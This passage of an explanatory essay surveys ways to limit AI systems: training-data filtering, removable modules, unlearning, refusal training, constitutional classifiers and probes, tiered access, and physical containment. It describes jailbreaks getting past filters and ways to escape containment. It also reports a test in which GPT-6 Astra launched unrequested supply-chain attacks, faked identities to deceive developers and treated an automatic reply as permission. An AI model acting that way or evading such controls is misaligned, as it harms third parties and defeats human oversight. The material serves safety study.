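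The filters were also hard to evaluate in advance. In Anthropic's tests on artificial documents, the best classifier was a large model with written instructions about what counted as harmful. But when the researchers added it as a second step in filtering real data, the model trained on that data scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. Filtering too aggressively did the most damage to ordinary chemistry and biology.

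*Deep Ignorance* deliberately removed too much material rather than too little, which may partly explain why its effect was larger, although the two projects used different models and tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. The arithmetic example suggests a reason: a missing fact is easier to restore when related facts remain.

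In the study closest to the cancer-drug case, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping biology. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a page about farming may contain one sentence about vaccines. They used a classifier to mark the medical words, then either ignored those words in training or replaced them with a blank marker.

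With the blank marker, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was only about one-thirtieth. The models with token filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model produced an answer that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering also reduced performance slightly in biology but did not affect less related subjects.

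Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford think this trend could reverse, however, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. They also found that small increases in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for errors, but it removes more harmless text and makes the model less capable overall.

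Some companies already filter their training data. OpenAI said it removed hazardous biosecurity material from the data for an open-weight model it released in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). But Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies reveal very little about what they do. This makes it hard to judge how far results from small models apply to the models people use.

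### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering depends on correctly labelling enormous amounts of text, and a developer who wants to give different customers different knowledge has to train a separate model for each combination. To avoid these problems, researchers have tried letting the model learn everything while storing the sensitive subject in a part of the network that they can later remove.

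In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia in a way meant to let them remove its knowledge of biology afterward. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Training on biology articles changed only this part. For articles they had identified as clearly not about biology, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. They trained the whole network as usual on most other articles. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

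This removed more biology than filtering did at any given level of general ability, though it required about 5% more computation. It also worked better when the labels were bad. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left about 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, but the model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million. Once the reserved part began to specialise in Spanish, most of what the model learned from the unlabelled Spanish text seems to have gone there too.

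*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. One test used an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off removed its subject about as well as filtering would have. One training run replaced five, and the operators could switch on any combination of modules. When only half the training text had labels, the modular method removed considerably more than filtering did.

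Removing a module may only partly remove a model's ability in that subject. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, a model without the module for stories about deadlines still predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model that was 61% of the way through its training. Stories about deadlines share most of their language with other stories, which limited how badly the model could do on them. The gap between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues speculate that larger models gain more from subject-specific knowledge, which general text can't replace.

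They also acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when a harmful ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. They do not know what happens to the separation when developers later train a model to follow instructions, a step used for nearly every commercial chatbot.

### Erasing a subject after training

A company that has bought a finished model can't filter the text the model learned from, so it would have to use *unlearning*, which is meant to erase a subject the model has already learned. A leading method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that text about the unwanted subject produces something close to random activity inside the network, while other text produces the usual activity.

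Unlearning can look very successful until someone trains the model again. Shilov and colleagues used an unlearning method called RMU to remove biology from their Wikipedia model, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of biology and other text. The model regained the biology knowledge of an unfiltered model in 50 steps, compared with 350 for the model with a removable part and 325 to 350 for the filtered models. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing RMU took about one thirteenth as much medical text as undoing their strongest filter, and RMU's resistance to being undone fell faster than filtering's as models grew. Roland and colleagues tested a different unlearning method and found that fine-tuning on about half a million tokens reversed most of its effect.

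Retraining can undo a protection even when the new text has nothing to do with the restricted subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested *circuit breaking*, which disrupts a model's internal processing of unwanted material, and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The protection quickly became ineffective, whereas models whose training data had been filtered to remove the subject learned nothing more about it. Circuit breaking probably failed because training applied afterwards usually suppresses abilities only shallowly and leaves them intact, so almost any further training can disturb the suppression.

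How much this matters depends on who can retrain the model. A chemist who can only type questions cannot run 50 training steps. But Shilov and colleagues cite other work in which people recovered supposedly erased information just by rephrasing their questions. An erased subject may therefore be only about as well protected as one the model has learned to avoid.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a possible compromise for models made of many sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process any one token. Further training stores hazardous material only in designated experts and teaches the others to do general work without them. Operators can then remove the designated experts. This keeps the knowledge out of the model only if the hazardous knowledge already in the remaining experts decays, and earlier erasure methods have tended to hide knowledge without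 destroying it.

### Working out what is missing

Removing every document about a subject might still leave traces of it in other documents. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French, although its developers had selected English documents, because some of those documents quoted French phrases. A stricter filter could have removed the phrases, but it is less clear what a filter should do when no single sentence contains the fact to be withheld.

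In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether language models can infer information that their training data only implies. They fine-tuned models on five tasks. In one, the examples gave distances between an unnamed city and known places, which together were enough to identify the city. The models could then state the implied information directly and combine it with other things they knew, without writing out any reasoning. This sometimes worked even when showing the same kind of examples in a prompt did not, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

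Other work suggests that models can draw on scattered parts of their training when they make inferences. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses models that describe behaviour they have only seen in examples, and models that learn more from sources that the rest of their training data shows to be reliable. It also examines whether facts learned earlier help a model explain examples it encounters later. A filter that checks one document at a time would miss these connections.

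This is probably the best experimental support for Yudkowsky's worry about the basement, but it falls well short of confirming it. The researchers trained the models on examples chosen to point to a hidden fact. The documents that remain after filtering may point to a missing fact much more weakly, or not at all. Treutlein and colleagues themselves called for more realistic tasks that are relevant to safety. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* evidently did not reconstruct much of the missing biology, since they scored around chance on the hardest form of the test.

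*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a practical filter has approved. It also leaves open how much innocuous data this would take and how the answer changes with scale. The removal experiments described here used models of at most about 7 billion parameters, so they can't settle what a much more capable model would infer.

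### Looking it up

A model doesn't need to infer a fact that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, each meant to be hard for non-experts but easy for anyone with the relevant summary. The filtered models performed well when they received the summary along with the question. Filtering had removed the facts but, as intended, left the ability to read. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness.

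Circuit breaking did better here because it also impaired the model's use of the supplied text. Combining it with filtering produced a stronger defence overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant passages.

One reply, made by O'Brien and colleagues, is that giving a model a search engine adds little danger, because a person could use the search engine without the model. This is reasonable for a single fact in a published paper, but less convincing if the model can collect fifty papers and work out how their findings fit together, which is much of what people want research assistants for. The reply also covers only misuse by people, since a system with aims of its own would benefit from the search engine even if a person could have used it without the system.

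For a system with access to a library, removing knowledge of a subject may be useful as a second defence, even if it could not contain the system alone. The system can look up what it lacks unless a monitor catches every dangerous search. A monitor that good might make removal unnecessary, but no monitor is perfect, and removal may make monitoring easier. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without knowledge of a subject has to do more of its reasoning about that subject in written steps, which gives a monitor more to examine.

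### Facts and the ability to discover them

Nearly all these experiments measure whether a model can recall information or predict text about a subject, not whether it could discover the information by research. The difference may be small for a chatbot that mostly repeats what people have written, but it could be very large for a system that does original research, whose job is to find things that were never in its training data.

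How well a system can be kept ignorant of a fact should depend on the kind of fact. Any system that can multiply can work out that 333 is not prime, and will soon do so if it has a reason to. But no system, however intelligent, can deduce what is in a particular basement without evidence about that basement. Much of science lies between these cases. A good chemist might predict from theory how an untested molecule behaves, but would want to test it in a laboratory to be sure.

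Removing the facts of a subject would still slow a research system down, perhaps a great deal. Many discoveries took generations of people and expensive equipment, and a system without the equipment could not repeat the experiments by thinking. But people first made those discoveries without being trained on them. As a system becomes better at research, it should need fewer of the original facts to reach the same conclusion. Keeping it ignorant of anything that requires observation then depends increasingly on whether it can run experiments, search the literature or ask someone, so containment has to rely more on causal control.

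A filtered system may also be able to find the gap in its knowledge without much difficulty. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could barely answer a medical question, but a simple test of their internal activity could still distinguish medical words from others almost as well as in an unfiltered model. That has a benefit, because training the model with the blank marker to refuse medical questions worked better than training an unfiltered one. These results don't show that the model was aware of a gap, but a research system that could recognise what it didn't know could work out roughly where to start looking for the missing knowledge.

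There is less evidence about knowledge that would matter for loss of control. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers, and Rathi and Radford suggest doing the same with information about how developers test and monitor AI systems. This might work for details such as the design of a particular monitor, which are like the contents of a basement. The general idea that a goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches you off is more like the fact about 333, because a system able to plan could probably work it out for itself.

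Keeping knowledge out of the system would also not give it better aims. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with earlier attempts to filter out toxic text, which had sometimes made models easier to make misbehave. They speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to help with harmful requests.

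### What the drug company could remove

The cancer-drug company could do without some subjects much more easily than others. It has no obvious need for a model that knows military history or election campaign techniques. If its supplier had trained a modular system, the company could order a version with computer security and virology switched off. A chemist who tried to misuse this version for hacking would get less help than from the full model, and could not restore the missing subject just by rewording the request.

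A model trained without material on computer security would still need to program, and a good programmer with access to manuals can learn about security flaws. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* mentions computer security as a case where it is unclear whether filtering can separate the harmful ability from the useful one, because attack and defence require much of the same knowledge. Filtering would make the model worse at hacking at first, but it might later learn what was removed.

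Poisons are a harder case, because a drug designer needs to know what damages healthy cells. Rathi and Radford removed medicine and kept most of biology, but the company would have to keep medicine and chemistry and remove only their harmful uses. Anthropic's experience suggests that a filter broad enough to do this reliably would start to damage the model's knowledge of chemistry. With a narrower filter, a model good enough to design new drugs might be able to reconstruct what was missing.

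If the company had already bought an ordinary general model, it would have fewer options. It could pay someone to apply unlearning, and the model might then pass an inspection that relied on asking it questions. Fine-tuning the model on the company's own records of failed drugs would be sensible, but it might restore some of the erased knowledge without the company noticing, so the inspector would have to repeat the tests after every round of training.

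The model would probably also have access to scientific journals, because a drug designer without recent results is at a serious disadvantage. The company could limit it to an approved collection of papers and block the open internet. That would help preserve any gaps the supplier had managed to create in the model's knowledge, but it is a restriction on what the model can access.

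## Restricting what a general system will say

A company that can't remove knowledge of poisons from its model can still try to stop the model from discussing them. Such output restrictions are now widely used. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described how they screen traffic to and from their models, according to a survey in *Exstill* (2026), a paper about computer chips. The cancer-drug company's supplier would probably have built in an output restriction before the company wrote any rules of its own.

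### Training a model to refuse

The simplest method changes the model itself. After a model has learned from a huge quantity of text, its developers train it further on sample conversations in which the assistant declines dangerous requests but helps with innocent ones about nearby subjects. This makes the model more likely to reply similarly in conversations it hasn't seen. The developers choose the examples, but they have to test the model to find out which requests it will refuse.

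Some users look for *jailbreaks*, ways of wording a request that get an answer the model would normally withhold. When Anthropic tested its Claude model on 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, the model on its own blocked only 14% of them. This suggests that trained refusal alone gives little protection against someone who has made the effort to find a jailbreak. The test doesn't show how often Claude would help ordinary users who asked for something dangerous, because every item in it was an attack.

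Refusals can also become less reliable when a developer releases a new model. In early tests, OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models were less resistant than the older GPT-6 Astra to attempts to get around their rules, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI then adjusted what the models refuse. A customer who had carefully tested the older model would have to repeat those tests on the new one.

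### Filters trained from written rules

A separate filter doesn't rely on the model to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic explain how to build one from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules describing which kinds of content to permit and which to restrict. The researchers use these rules to generate many artificial exchanges, each labelled harmful or harmless, and then train classifiers to tell the two apart.

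They found it essential to describe permitted content as well as restricted content. A classifier trained only on forbidden examples might learn to block any mention of a dangerous chemical. For the drug company, one permitted category might be the side effects of chemotherapy. If a new threat appears, developers can revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

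Anthropic used two classifiers. One read each request before the model answered, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off partway. With both in place, the success rate of the test jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant.

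Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to make the system stronger while using less computation. The earlier answer classifier was given only the answer, and an answer such as "about forty, twice a day" could be about press-ups or pills. The researchers replaced both classifiers with a single one that reads the question and answer together. This worked better but took 50% more computation.

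They offset the extra computation by adding a screen that needs little of it. The screen checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a better classifier. Frequent false alarms are acceptable because each one leads only to a second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google's work on similar filters, traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a simple first layer quickly dismissed most of the candidates.

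In the final version, the screen is a *linear probe*, which takes the model's internal activity as input instead of its words. A list of numbers, ψ, describes this activity at one token. The probe computes a score z = W·ψ + b, which is a sum of these numbers weighted by learned weights W, plus a constant b. A standard formula then converts z into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The model already computes ψ to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. In one example in the paper, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate language model would.

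The probe is harder to train than to run because each training label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. A harmless exchange and a harmful one may open with the same innocent sentences. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give those sentences a probability of harm of about one half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the token's score and a smaller τ concentrates the weight on the highest scores. Innocent openings then count very little, while confident false alarms count heavily. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word can't trigger the probe. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's score.

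The researchers paid people to try to make each version of the system answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a vulnerability as serious if a single method got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Filter | Added computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious holes per 1,000 attempts | Share of real queries refused |
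|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the new system needs less extra computation. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computation used to run the model. The evidence on how well each version resists attack is weaker, because the last three rows are based on two, five and one discoveries, and differences that small could easily be chance. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final version. Expert testers had found such methods against the version in the third row, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

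The new system's refusal rate of 0.05% is also probably a smaller advance on the original 0.38 points than it appears. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real queries. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the new design, perhaps the threshold the researchers set for blocking.

### When almost every request is harmless

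Even these low refusal rates can block many harmless requests, because a popular model receives an enormous number of requests and very few of them are dangerous. Suppose that people send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests and lets 5 through, but it also stops about 50,000 harmless ones. Only about 1 in every 527 blocked requests is harmful.

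The provider couldn't easily have people check the blocked requests, because 50,000 of them at two minutes each would take one person most of a working year. If the filter wrongly blocked only 0.05% of harmless requests, close to the rate Anthropic measured, about 5,000 would go unanswered. About 1 blocked request in 54 would then be harmful. Lowering the threshold to catch some of the five harmful requests the filter misses would block more harmless ones.

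Whether 95% is good enough depends on what a single success would allow and how many times someone can try. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, independent of the others, 14 attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a person may learn from failures, and the provider may notice them and close the account.

The average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users are blocked most often. If 1% of the 10 million requests concerned biology and all the false alarms fell on them, the filter would block about half of all harmless biology questions and no harmless questions on other subjects. Real filters are unlikely to be so lopsided, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. The drug company sends little else, so it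 could learn very little about its own false-alarm rate from one measured across all of a provider's customers.

### One model for different customers

Providers have tried to reduce this drawback by applying different restrictions to different customers. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, but an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions on certain topics. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure.

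Anthropic said that it had set Fable 5's safeguards cautiously, and that they were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, sometimes by harmless requests. One session may contain many queries, and Fable's filters cover more subjects, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the research figure of 0.05% of queries. Even so, customers must have run into the safeguards far more often than one would expect from the research figure.

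Anthropic kept the arrangement for later versions. Its September announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), described the pair as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

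Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Claude Opus 5. This is awkward for the cancer-drug company, which wanted to permit only its own subject, one of the few its supplier restricts. To use the stronger model for its main work, the company would have to apply for Mythos through Anthropic's verification programme for the life sciences. If Anthropic approved the application, the company would get a model with fewer output restrictions than the publicly available one.

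OpenAI has taken a similar approach in cybersecurity. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reviews code for flaws and repairs them. But it will not write a *proof-of-concept exploit*, a working demonstration that a flaw can be used to break in, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Android Central adds that trusted users in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security defenders, would eventually get access to more complex work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already given vetted defenders a less restricted version of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol after many complained of frequent refusals. On 5 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for people who look for security flaws. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) describes it as built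 to keep that work in scope.

Later in November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 to the public. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* warns that this gave all customers abilities comparable to those OpenAI had reserved for vetted teams two weeks earlier. The model may well have those abilities, but ordinary customers cannot use all of them because OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky security requests. Infobae reports that OpenAI admits the new model, though more capable overall, is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

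### Why harm doesn't follow the boundaries of a topic

Tiered access is sensible because a filter cannot always determine from a request whether the user means harm. A bank's engineer and a thief might both ask for code that exploits the same flaw, the engineer to prove that the bank needs to fix it and the thief to steal from the bank. The subject, wording and correct answer could all be identical. OpenAI has acknowledged that its limits on Astra will stop some legitimate efforts to repair vulnerable systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

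Checking who the customer is adds information that the request lacks, but it doesn't reveal what each user intends. A verified laboratory may employ a dishonest chemist, and a thief may steal an engineer's password. Checking also favours large organisations that can fill in the forms over a volunteer who maintains widely used software alone.

Harm also depends on what the person already knows. A burglar might ask one chatbot when a museum closes and another how a common type of alarm works, then learn from a friend which door the guards use. None of these answers is dangerous alone. A filter that checks one conversation can't detect what the person learned elsewhere, and even a provider that searched all its records wouldn't find what a rival's model or a library had supplied. Blocking every question that might contribute to a burglary would mean blocking questions about opening hours.

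Developers' own systems distinguish a conversation's topic from whether it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI filter in which a fast classifier first checks only whether an exchange concerns biology. If it does, a slower model assesses whether the content is dangerous.

A system that reacts too strongly to the look of a subject obstructs harmless work. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models declined to engage when researchers gave them biological sequences to screen for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished them much better, declining 76.4% and 6.6%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined. *BioFirewall* warns against treating a refusal as a judgement that a sequence is hazardous, since a model may decline without having examined it. Sonnet 5's refusals would therefore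 frustrate an honest drug designer and be of little use to a safety inspector.

Filters of this kind are still useful, although people have circumvented them and there are theoretical limits on what a filter much weaker than the model it guards can catch. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, after a technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, found a way past the safeguards of every system it had examined by the end of 2025. But the time its testers needed to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report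 pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

Evading a filter can also make a model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two evasion methods on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. An attacker might therefore get past the filter and receive bad advice, though the gap between the two results suggests that a better method might reduce accuracy less.

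All these tests concern filters that forbid a few subjects, whereas the drug company's rule forbids all but one, so its filter would have to recognise any other subject in disguise. Lei and colleagues' experiments, in which models answered most disguised off-topic questions, suggest that this could be difficult. A filter trained from a constitution might do better than the written instructions they tested, and the company could easily write "permit cancer drugs" into one. Such a filter would still mostly block harmless requests, such as those for help with algebra.

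### What remains beneath the filter

Testers sometimes switch filters off to find out what a model can do. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI says it tests under deliberately permissive conditions, partly to learn whether people could misuse a model for cyberattacks. The results describe the same model every customer uses, although customers shouldn't be able to get the same behaviour from it.

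One such test, published in December 2026, shows how much ability can remain. AISI built a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberate way in, then told the models to take control of the research department's computers without further guidance. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

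The network was easier to attack than a well-run company's. Nobody was watching for intruders, some of the usual Windows protections were off, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But the experiment still shows that a public model that declines to write a small exploit may be capable of a much larger attack.

AISI asked for the attack in that test, but in September 2026 it had reported attacks that nobody requested. It gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated security test before the model's public release, with the cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of its runs, Astra completed a *supply-chain attack* (slipping harmful code into software that other people rely on) against targets outside the scope of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

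During the attacks, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model also sent harmless contributions first to win a reviewer's approval. Astra often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

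AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the simulation were in scope. This reduced the problem, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet, so ambiguous instructions can't explain all of the behaviour. One might expect a similar result from a rule about topics that depends on the model to follow it.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. This reverses AISI's ranking, in which Astra behaved worse than Sol. The two organisations used different tasks, and conduct probably varies a lot from task to task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

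The AISI result shows that Astra could carry out such an attack in a simulation, and that its training did not reliably stop it from doing so unasked. It doesn't show how often the public product would do the same, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this activity and might have stopped most or nearly all of the attempts. Multiplying 29.2% by the share of jailbreaks that get past another company's classifier would not give the rate with safeguards on, because an agent posting a comment under a false name is very different from a person asking about nerve gas.

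The percentage also comes from a single scenario, which AISI based on earlier incidents. AISI gave the model a summary of previous failed attempts, which may have made a drastic approach more attractive. Astra may also have noticed signs that its environment was simulated. It could have behaved worse because nothing seemed to be at stake, or better because it suspected a test. AISI concluded only that such behaviour was possible outside a simulation.

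### What output restrictions were built to stop

Output restrictions give useful but limited protection against misuse. They make it much harder for a casual user to get detailed help in a few dangerous subjects, and they force a determined attacker to spend more time and money for worse answers. They work best when a few well-understood harms matter far more than everything else, as with nerve agents, and when the provider can accept losing some business in nearby fields. They are weaker in cybersecurity, where defenders need many of the same answers as attackers. They also don't stop misuse by a person whom the provider has wrongly approved.

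Anthropic says the cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable exist "to guard against misuse", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI separates the danger of malicious people using a model as capable as Astra from the danger of the model itself taking unauthorised action. Its safeguards for Astra include trained refusal, protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop unauthorised action by the model.

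A content filter is poorly suited to preventing loss of control because it compares text with a description of dangerous material, and a model pursuing its own aims might never produce any. If the drug company's model had access to the email server, it could forward a password in a message that contained no chemistry, which a filter for poisons isn't designed to catch. The filter also covers only the routes on which someone has installed it. Developers switch it off for some tests and loosen it for approved customers, but the underlying model stays the same.

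Classifiers could still help if developers trained them to recognise misconduct by the model. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI now looks for signs of misaligned behaviour in every public use in which Astra operates tools, which it says takes significant computing power. OpenAI also believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented its agents from breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But such monitoring is a form of causal control, because it has to detect unauthorised actions by the model, whatever the subject, and stop them in time.

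## Restricting what the system can physically reach

A computer program affects the world only through physical processes. If the computer is not connected to anything, running the program only produces heat and changes the contents of memory chips, whatever information the program contains. A model's perfect recipe for nerve gas can hurt someone only if it gets out through a network cable, a laboratory robot or a person reading the screen. The case for causal control rests on this fact. If the cancer-drug company could close or narrow every channel out of its model, it would not need to find out which subjects the model had learned.

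Restricting what a model can physically reach might work where topic restrictions fail. A more capable model may find more ways past a filter, but the machine it runs on doesn't gain cables as the model improves. The model may still find routes out that nobody had identified, such as a flaw in the software meant to confine it.

### Cutting channels and keeping a switch

The first physical measure in Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 paper on oracles is isolation. The oracle would run on its own hardware in a secure place, shielded from radio signals and without robot arms or other manipulators. The operators could also reset it to an earlier state between questions.

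Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, treat containment as a computer security problem. They recommend the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The drug company's model needs files about proteins but not the payroll system. They also explain why a system with a harmless task might try to get more access than its developers gave it.

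Their example is an AI whose only objective is a high score in the game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already used bugs in the game to reach the highest score it can store, 2^31 − 1. If software outside the game could record a higher score, the AI might exploit flaws in that software too, and eventually run its own code on a server. From there it might discover the internet and other copies of the game with low scores. The AI's objective never extends beyond Mario, so a rule that it work only on Mario might not prevent any of this.

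Babcock and colleagues want researchers to test such systems inside a *container*, a layer of software that keeps the AI within limits and makes the test results trustworthy. The container should block unintended communication channels, including radio interference and data left on a disk from an earlier test. It should stop the AI from altering the logs and from removing or closely studying the tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut the AI down when something looks wrong. Researchers should also be able to repeat a run exactly, keep simultaneous tests from communicating, and restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards.

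An *air gap*, the physical separation of a computer from any network, meets only some of these requirements. It doesn't stop the AI from falsifying a test or changing the hardware so that something survives into the next test. Air gaps are also less reliable than they sound, because developers sometimes connect the isolated computer to a network to get around a technical problem.

Software barriers have a worse record. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) found that every major product for isolating programs had had a critical flaw discovered in the previous two years. It therefore proposes nesting several different barriers, with alarms that give people time to react when the inner ones fail. If three barriers each had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail once in a million times. But the failures are unlikely to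 be independent if a single AI that is good at finding flaws is working on all three.

More protection usually makes developers' work harder. Babcock and colleagues describe containment as light, medium or heavy according to how much it hinders developers. Their measures range from an accessible off-button, which is light, to restricting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers, which is heavy. In 2016 they thought light measures were enough for the research of the day but would probably not be enough for an AI that could improve itself. Heavy containment can also fail because a researcher who can't get any work done may disable an important part of it.

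The off-button works only if the AI can't disable it, and it stops only what is running on that machine. It can't recall an email the AI has sent or delete a copy of the AI on someone else's computer. Tripwires and monitoring matter as much as the button, because the company's chemists might leave a misbehaving model running for weeks if its drug designs were good.

In the 2017 guidelines, the three researchers describe containment as a way to test AI systems while developers try to give them better aims and a willingness to accept correction, not as a long-term solution. Containment is still important for this limited purpose, because a developer can't learn whether a system is safe without running it somewhere.

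### A box that leaks nothing

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered the ideal version of such a test. People would create advanced AI systems inside a simulated world from which nothing could escape, study them there, and decide later whether to give them access to ours. He called this a *leakproof singularity*. A singularity is a rapid process in which AI systems design ever more intelligent successors. He concluded that a truly leakproof singularity is impossible, or at least pointless.

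His reason is that an AI has to affect people to be of any use or interest to them. Even watching it lets information out to them. The drug company could seal its model in concrete and never look at it, but that would be pointless. Once a chemist reads the name of a molecule on a screen, the model has affected something outside the box, and a sufficiently intelligent model might be able to exploit this.

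Chalmers also thought that people would have to stop information from leaking in. A system far more intelligent than any human could learn a lot about human psychology from our texts, and might then work out how to behave so that its observers would release it. He recommended telling such systems as little as possible about us, and even avoiding quirks in the simulation that might reveal its designers. Here, keeping a subject from the system would support causal control.

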